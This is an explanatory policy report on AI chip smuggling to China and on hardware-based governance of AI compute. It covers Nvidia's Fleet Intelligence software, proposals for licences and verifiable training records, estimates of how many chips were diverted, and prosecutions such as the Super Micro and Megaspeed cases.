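*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, said Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature privately for months. Customers could install it as an optional update. It would use signal delay to indicate which country a chip was in and draw on the chip's confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and let the chip prove its identity.

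In its own announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software as a maintenance tool. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for spotting overheating, wasted power and failing parts, and mentioned location only as a way of grouping machines on a dashboard. It repeated that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This fit the position Reber had taken in August, since customers would choose to install the program and could remove it.

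The company released the service free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. Early users included Lambda and IREN, which rent out AI computing power. They had an ordinary business reason to use it, because an operator with thousands of GPUs loses money whenever one sits idle or fails mid-job.

### What Fleet Intelligence can detect

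The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent streams readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In its release post, Nvidia lists readings of power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the state of the connections between chips. The agent can only read the machine's condition, not change its settings. Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can see what the agent collects.

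Customers view the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its users, which it plans to use to predict failures. As Nvidia describes it, the customer uses the tool to verify the identity and location of its chips during a BIS audit, and BIS does not get a feed of its own.

Attestation is the part of Fleet Intelligence most useful for export controls. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them using certificates stored on the device, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A dummy server with a copied serial-number label would not pass. But Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so an H100 or H200 can use it to report its temperature but not to prove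 its identity. Researchers have built location checks on H100s that rely on such proofs, so the limit appears to be in Nvidia's product rather than the chip.

The release post does not explain how Nvidia confirms where the machines are. It refers to "compute zones", which are groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If the customer names the zone when enrolling, the dashboard shows only the location the customer claimed. A timed reply, as in the Reuters description, would be better evidence because the customer cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

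A dishonest owner can remove the agent from its servers, which is easier than faking their location. Suppose a cloud company in Johor enrols 1,000 Blackwell GPUs and later sends 200 of them to Shenzhen. If it removes the agent from those servers before they leave, Nvidia will receive only true readings, the dashboard will show 800 GPUs where they should be, and the company can say that the others are in storage or under repair.

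To catch this, someone other than the owner would have to keep the original list of 1,000 chips, check each one at times the owner did not choose, and investigate any that did not respond. The agent runs on a computer that the owner controls, so a skilled owner might alter what it sends. The GPU's signature protects the firmware measurements it covers, but whether the signature can withstand an attack on the chip's key is a separate problem.

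Nvidia could supply much of what is missing. It has its own sales records and runs the service that would detect when an enrolled chip stopped reporting. It would need to match those records to the service's data, trace chips sold through distributors, and decide when to tell BIS. In its original form, the tool let customers decide whether their chips reported at all.

### From an option to a requirement

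In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Bot Mutiny says that the company declined to answer directly and instead sent a statement saying that governments and journalists had found "insignificant diversion", which was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. If that is right, it is a serious argument against a mandate, because every exporter would bear the cost of stopping a trivial amount of smuggling. It is also an argument against most other efforts to stop smuggling, including the one Nvidia announced the following month.

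The magazine published Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances on 12 November. Bot Mutiny says the magazine judged that these assurances went further than anything Nvidia had said in public, but the admission quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund comes close to them. Foster did not ask why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily, so his account does not show whether it was worried about cost, its customers or the precedent.

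By then Nvidia was in serious political trouble over reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia announced that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. On 30 November, the day before Huang faced questions in the House, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

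In the same announcement, Nvidia promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and created a chief compliance officer role that reports to both the chief executive and the board. It also said it would apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide, and supported efforts in Congress to write them into law. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

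Nvidia changed its position more on user choice than on technology. It still relies on read-only software and has not accepted kill switches or controls fixed in hardware. But in August 2025 it had defended software that users control and consent to, whereas a neocloud in Singapore can now refuse the software only by not buying Nvidia's chips. The industry association will also find it harder to call tracking infeasible when its best-known member requires it of customers, although this requirement does not show that the software would stop a determined smuggler.

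The requirement does not cover American neoclouds, large general cloud providers, or companies that run chips for their own use. Leaving out the first two may be sensible, since US authorities can reach them more easily. The last omission matters more, because a shell company can claim to be buying servers for itself. In its paragraph on the requirement, Nvidia gives no starting date and does not say what will happen to a neocloud that refuses or stops reporting.

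On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards. His testimony departed from his "no evidence" statement of May 2025. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, says Huang testified that he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. The two statements are compatible if he learned of it after May that year.

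Some senators did not accept that explanation. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). "I made statements that were truthful," Huang testified (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). The day before the hearing, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) described his defence as a claim that Nvidia did not know. One Republican senator was demanding the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it.

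McGuire thinks the hearings revealed at least a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and showed the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. He complains that Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Huang said he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold Nvidia's chips to. This is roughly right legally, provided that Nvidia did not know of a planned diversion or ignore warning signs. McGuire reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's new software requirement would reach such a buyer only if the companies selling to it passed the requirement on.

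## The case for building wider rules into AI hardware

Nvidia's monitoring software can help a customer show that a Blackwell chip is genuine and where it is, but it does not show whether the chip is training a model for a weapons laboratory or for a hospital. Some researchers want the hardware to provide evidence of how it is being used and, in the more ambitious designs, to stop working when its user breaks a rule.

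Supporters want to build wider rules into AI chips because the chips are hard to hide. A developer can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes, but large-scale training takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, summarizes the argument that outsiders can detect computing on this scale, regulators can measure it, and suppliers can refuse to sell the hardware it needs. The chips also depend on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. If those firms cooperated, every new AI chip could leave the factory with the same built-in checks and an entry in a register.

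### How to catch a forbidden training run

Shavit (2023) proposed the most detailed early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). The scheme assumes a rule about training, such as a ban on unapproved runs above a certain size, and a developer who will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. An inspector has to catch that developer without seeing its trade secrets.

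A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies that slice into the owner's storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. It keeps the fingerprint where the owner cannot alter it, or sends it to a server the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load a decoy model just beforehand.

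An inspector can learn little from a fingerprint alone, so the developer must also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Rerunning the training from a true transcript should closely reproduce the slice that the chip saved. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only a few stretches, each from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results closely match the saved copies. Both sides do this on a cluster that they jointly trust and have disconnected from outside networks. If the transcript is genuine, the inspector can use it to check whether the size of the run, the data and the finished model's abilities comply with the rule.

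All this fails if the developer owns chips the inspector doesn't know about. Shavit therefore wants governments to track each chip from the factory to its final owner and keep a directory, much as they account for nuclear material. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, confirm that the owner still has them, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of a company's chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly spends a year on a run of about 10²⁵ operations, the size above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The run would occupy about 314 of the chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the probability that it has saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with probability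 q = 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. The probability that n inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when n is about 770. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the company by checking fewer than 1% of its chips in a year. However, snapshots saved before the run crossed the legal limit would not show a violation, so Shavit guarantees this detection rate only for runs that reach twice the limit.

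Shavit estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would double the work of finding a training run of the same size. But the largest runs have also grown, and larger runs leave evidence on more chips.

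The weakest part of the scheme is the transcript. In 2023 nobody had a provably secure way to tell a genuine transcript from a forgery, and Ansari still listed the problem as needing research in April 2026. Some tricks are simple to prevent. For example, a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped, but the inspector can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula. However, no existing method has a proven defence against a government that uses more computing power on a forgery than on the original run.

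Many of the same chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt, and anyone trying to cheat would want to use those. The scheme also does not cover older chips that lack the necessary security features, and it cannot recall a model that someone has already trained and copied.

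Shavit did see a use for it in export controls. Washington restricts chip sales to China partly because it cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones. If the two governments agreed on permitted uses and could verify compliance, they might be able to relax some restrictions. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could not support such an agreement, because a chip in Shanghai would fail them however it was used.

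### Licences, limited links and proof of use

Two American research organisations took up these ideas in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presented them as an improvement to export controls. It argued that the existing controls had to be very broad to work, which hurt American companies, and that checks on the chip would let officials target particular users and uses instead. RAND's report on hardware-enabled governance worked out two mechanisms, a licence that expires and a limit on connections between chips. The table compares the main proposals, using Ansari's readiness ratings from April 2026.

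| Mechanism | Rule it would serve | Hardware it needs | Readiness | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Only approved owners may keep using a chip | A security module that checks a signed licence and slows or stops the chip without one | Needs research to withstand a determined owner; simpler versions could build on existing security features | The licensor, by refusing to renew |
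| Limited links | Nobody may join chips into an unapproved large cluster | Chips or network equipment that restrict traffic outside an approved group | Speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment | Whoever approves the groups, by blocking a competitor's growth |
| Workload attestation | The actual computation must match what the user declared | A protected area on the chip, a secret key and trusted firmware | Needs research | Whoever receives the proofs, by demanding more detail than the rule requires |
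| Flexible guarantee | Any of these rules, and others added later | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip | Needs research | Whoever can change the rules |

An operating licence works much like a software subscription. The chipmaker or a regulator signs a small file for a particular chip, and the chip runs normally until the licence expires. RAND called its version "offline licensing" because the owner can load the file without a continuous connection between the chip and the licensor. As Ansari describes it, an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared the idea with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra processor features.

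The licence has to expire because the owner controls every message that reaches the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an owner could block a command to stop. The owner cannot forge a renewal without the signing key.

Expiring licences also change the danger Nvidia described when it called kill switches a gift to hackers. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences, which would help smugglers but would not disable any chips. To shut down a country's chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the current licences ran out. Longer licences would make that harder but would also slow enforcement. With a 90-day licence, a server diverted to Shenzhen the day after renewal would work there for almost three months. The firmware remains a separate risk, because someone who could sign a malicious update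 might disable a chip even if its licence was still valid.

CNAS argued that leading chips already contain many of the necessary parts. Apple uses similar functions to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But neither company designed its system to withstand an owner with a laboratory and a strong reason to break it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work, most of it on physical security, and Ansari reports that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. CNAS proposed starting sooner with firmware licences on chips going to places with a high risk of diversion, and hardening later generations against tampering.

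If a single module enforces the licence, an attacker only has to defeat that module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation and controls a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks have to be part of the chip's original design, though, so they can't be added to the millions of chips already in use.

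Limits on the connections between chips are meant for customers the US government would trust to run a chatbot but not to train a leading model. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while a chatbot sends out only text. RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal would allow fast connections within a group of approved chips and slow ones to everything outside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside connection just wide enough for a model's answers. An inspector could verify this setup without reading any of the customer's code. The owner might welcome the limit because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions, a narrow outside connection also makes a model harder to steal.

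Progress in training methods is undermining this approach. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but they show that slow links do not rule out joint training. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte per second outside an approved group. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without restricting legitimate scientific computing, so any number in a regulation would be a guess.

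Workload attestation goes beyond proving a chip's identity to proving what the chip has computed. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose code and data even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The H100 has one. In principle, a developer could use workload attestation to prove that a training run stayed below a limit or that a model passed a certain safety test, without revealing the model.

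In practice this worked best for small jobs. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would. The H100 also has counters that record its arithmetic operations and the traffic between chips. These would be a cheap way to measure a training run, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to falsify the numbers.

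### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The mathematician David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a design that combines all these functions. An early description, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

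In the version that Petrie and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA, a second computer called a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors, and if someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that destroy the AI chip. The sensors that trigger this response are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely.

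The guarantee processors issue signed receipts for the work their chips do. Suppose three chips contribute two, three and four units of computing to a model. Their receipts travel with the intermediate results and add up to nine. The developer can then prove to a regulator that the total was below ten without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Receipts can also prove that a data centre did not carry out a secret training run. If its declared jobs account for all the computing its chips could have done that month, it had no capacity left for one. This compute accounting works only if the regulator knows about every chip in the building.

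The same processor can enforce rules as well as report on compliance. It might stop a training run at a set limit, or require a licence only for very large runs. It could also shut down unless the owner installs a firmware update every few months, which would keep its security and rules current.

No chip does all of this yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a second processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests certifying the processor under a standard like the one the US government already uses for hardware that stores cryptographic keys. The designers also hoped export controls would create early demand, and pointed to the security requirements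 in the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has since withdrawn.

A more basic limit is that a processor cannot detect why someone is running a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses, where the computation may be identical whether the user means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Even a perfect flexHEG could therefore enforce an export control that limits the size of a training run far more easily than one that bans military use.

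### Using the same functions to verify a treaty

Inspectors who verify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Most proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore rely on some record of what the chips did.

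States could begin with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart judge that most technical methods need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. The next step would be compute accounting, in which inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs on machines both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart call such machines "a tall order".

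Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which combines inspections with checks on and off the chip. They found that the proposals concentrate on controlling chips in monitored buildings, where an inspector could cut the power as a last resort. The search for chips outside those buildings would fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres above about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

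The claim that AI chips are easy to count holds for new chips, which factories can count, but hundreds of thousands of existing chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner or location. Any chip smuggled today could join the hidden stock that inspectors would have to find under a future treaty, so better enforcement of export controls now would make such a treaty easier to verify.

Rival governments would also have to trust the verifying hardware, and China has little reason to trust a security processor designed in California. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that states could review an existing design together or develop a new one jointly. Two hostile blocs could also each make a guarantee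 processor to the same specification and put both in every device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. If this raised the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, Aarne and Petrie think the increase would be tolerable, though the figures are illustrative.

A factory might still depart from an agreed chip design. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to detect tampering between a chip's design and its manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

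Some of the newest work avoids the problem by measuring from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the owner's declarations, but it does not deal with undeclared clusters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a GPU draws. Its data come from an Nvidia H200 running training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work, and include cases where training was hidden inside a job declared as ordinary use. Such methods could suit older chips that have no security module, but they would need far more testing in full-sized data centres, against operators who deliberately shape their power use or traffic.

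Verification would matter only if states chose to keep the agreement. In a simple game-theoretic model built by Petrie and colleagues, states stay in if three conditions hold: others would detect a breach early enough to limit the cheat's chance of winning the race to 75%, uncontrolled AI development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth not much more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At these thresholds, cheating and staying in are worth roughly the same. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the value of staying in. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, or thinks victory would be worth ten times as much, would cheat even under good verification.

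### Who would hold the keys

The most divisive objection to these proposals is that an operating licence gives its issuer continuing power over computers that belong to someone else. In a trade dispute, the US government could let the licences of a foreign bank or ministry lapse without sending anyone abroad or proving anything in court. Ansari regards this as the main obstacle to remote disablement, greater than the engineering difficulties, because many states would refuse to give another government such leverage.

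Opponents of location checks fear that they will lead to wider rules, and the technical change needed is small. A chip that can answer a timed message from a landmark server could, with different firmware, run only if the server confirmed that it was in an approved place. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever ran the servers could decide which places counted, or disable a particular chip by having the servers ignore it. Representative Foster, who co-sponsors the location bill, already plans to follow it with a licensing bill. CNAS presents it as an advantage that governments "need not" immediately use the security features once they are in the chips. A buyer in Jakarta may reasonably see this as a warning, since it would be accepting today's rule and any others Washington adds during the chip's life.

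Turning a location check into a kill switch would still require another public decision by Congress or BIS. But that barrier is political, and foreign buyers have no say in whether it stays.

The designers propose offline licences as a safeguard, so that the owner would not need a permanent connection through which the licensor could monitor or interfere with the machine. The licensor could still refuse to renew the licence. They also propose open designs, which would let outsiders search for backdoors. Nvidia and AMD are among the companies that have agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware. But publishing the design does not limit what the holder of the signing key can do.

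A more useful protection for bystanders is a minimum set of uses that no one can withdraw, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset. A chip with an expired licence might still work in small clusters, so a hospital could keep reading scans but a company could not train a large model. Smugglers could also use these small clusters, which weakens the licence as an export control, but they would lose the large clusters that matter most.

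The flexHEG designers would also consider leaving out enforcement altogether. They argue that a device that only produces proofs gives governments no new coercive power, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The first point is fair about the device itself. The second is less reassuring, because automatic receipts would make surveillance of computing much cheaper, and a government could order companies on its territory to hand over the detailed versions.

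Their main answer to abuse by a single state is to divide control among several. How well this works depends on how many governments must sign a licence. If all of them must sign, any one can shut the chip down by refusing. If one signature is enough, no government can shut the chip down alone, but a single sympathetic government can license smuggled chips. Requiring a majority is a compromise, but it still lets most of the governments act together against the rest. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and no settled answer to what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

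Shared control also suits a treaty much better than it suits export controls. The United States restricts chips for its own security policy, often against the wishes of the buyer's government, and it would gain little from a licence that Malaysia or China could also sign. It therefore has little reason to offer shared control while it uses these mechanisms to enforce its own rules, even though shared control would do more than any other safeguard to make them acceptable abroad.

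## How many chips are diverted, and which checks would catch them

Whether exported chips need a location check, let alone a built-in licence, depends partly on how many are diverted and whether cheaper checks would catch them. Nvidia has called the diversion insignificant, though its chief executive now accepts that some occurs. Most outside estimates are in the hundreds of thousands of chips. Nobody can count diverted chips directly, so every estimate includes a guess about undiscovered smuggling.

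### Estimates from cases and sellers

Early guesses were low. CNAS (2023) expected hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, to reach China that year. It thought most smugglers were independent entrepreneurs, but expected larger and better organised operations to follow.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers started with reports from six news outlets, in which sellers described deals such as a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though the researchers considered this data patchy and probably unreliable.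 Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

To estimate a total from these fragments, the researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and re-export part of the order. The simulation repeatedly drew values for the unknowns, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, so it produced a range of possible totals rather than a sum of known cases.

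The most detailed estimate since then is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. It measures smuggling through the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, counts as about two and a half. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

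Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, which is Epoch's median assumption, the true total is four times the known total. At a detection rate of 10% it would be ten times, and at 80% only 1.25 times. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch drew on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). This method gave a median of 530,000.

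The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but they share some evidence, because the same news reports often describe both how chips left the legal market and who sold them in China. Epoch also acknowledges that averaging the two models narrows the final range, making the answer look more certain than either model does alone.

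Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, in which case the documented total would fall by about 40%. Other estimates provide little independent support. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's model of Chinese sellers also draws on CNAS.

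Even so, the problem is hard to call insignificant. Epoch estimates that China lawfully imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. The low end of its estimate for smuggled chips is higher than that.

### Customs data and documented shipments

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on what smugglers tell reporters. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices Epoch uses for the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a large amount for one route, but well below Epoch's total.

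The gap may also have innocent causes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Chinese figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwanese figures as an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

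SemiAnalysis suspects that the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia contain AI chips because they cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. It estimates the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of that could be lawful, because the US has allowed sales of H200s to China since December 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have arrived.

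SemiAnalysis also claims that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power more than a million H100s, have ended up in China. The claim is based partly on private data that outsiders cannot check. The article calls the public trade statistics "infallible", which is hard to reconcile with its own explanation of why those statistics disagree.

At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only what it could document. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over seven months as part of larger contracts. These figures are among the firmest available, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the problem. A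 search for shipments of Nvidia chips would miss, for example, servers that a smuggler had declared as toys.

### How the main cases came to light

Court cases are better evidence of diversion than market estimates, at least once a court has reached a verdict, because prosecutors have to prove particular shipments. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 and describes a common pattern of shell companies and false paperwork.

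The largest case concerns Super Micro. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that most of them went on to China. Epoch points out that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025.

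Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the trial will not begin until March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt, so the case against Liaw and the full $2.5 billion remain allegations.

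BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the case became public. Location data could have raised the alarm earlier still, because thousands of chips would have failed to respond from the country where they were supposed to be. But a simple check of power capacity might have been enough. Grunewald reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON and that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has a few hundred megawatts in total, so asking where OBON planned to install the servers would have given grounds to stop the sale.

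In the earlier $160 million case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling H100s and H200s. The $160 million includes attempted exports, and Epoch's list includes only the 1,776 chips that Epoch believes, based on the plea agreement, reached China. It is less clear what first led investigators to the company. A location requirement that applies only to licensed exports would probably not have caught the smuggling, since a smuggler who buys chips inside the United States will not comply with an export rule when shipping them abroad. Nvidia would also have had to build the check into chips it sold in the United States.

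Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over server sales worth $390 million. Epoch's list divides that sum between Li Ming, with about 5,600 H100s, and a cloud company called Aperia, with about 10,000. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald. Singapore's home affairs minister said that an anonymous tip had started the investigation and that the servers had gone to Malaysia, which might not have been their final destination. A location check would have shown that the servers had left Singapore, but under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, a move to Malaysia would not count as diversion to a destination of concern.

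*Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

Malaysian customs officers have caught two shipments before they left the country. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars and declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Another shipment, worth 12.2 million US dollars, was falsely labeled as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both were bound for another Asian destination. A timed location check could not have tracked either shipment while it was in crates.

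### Megaspeed in December 2026

Megaspeed is the hardest case to assess because the basic facts are in dispute. The Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told officials they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

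Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, which has generally been legal, so a Chinese user is not in itself evidence that a chip has been moved to China.

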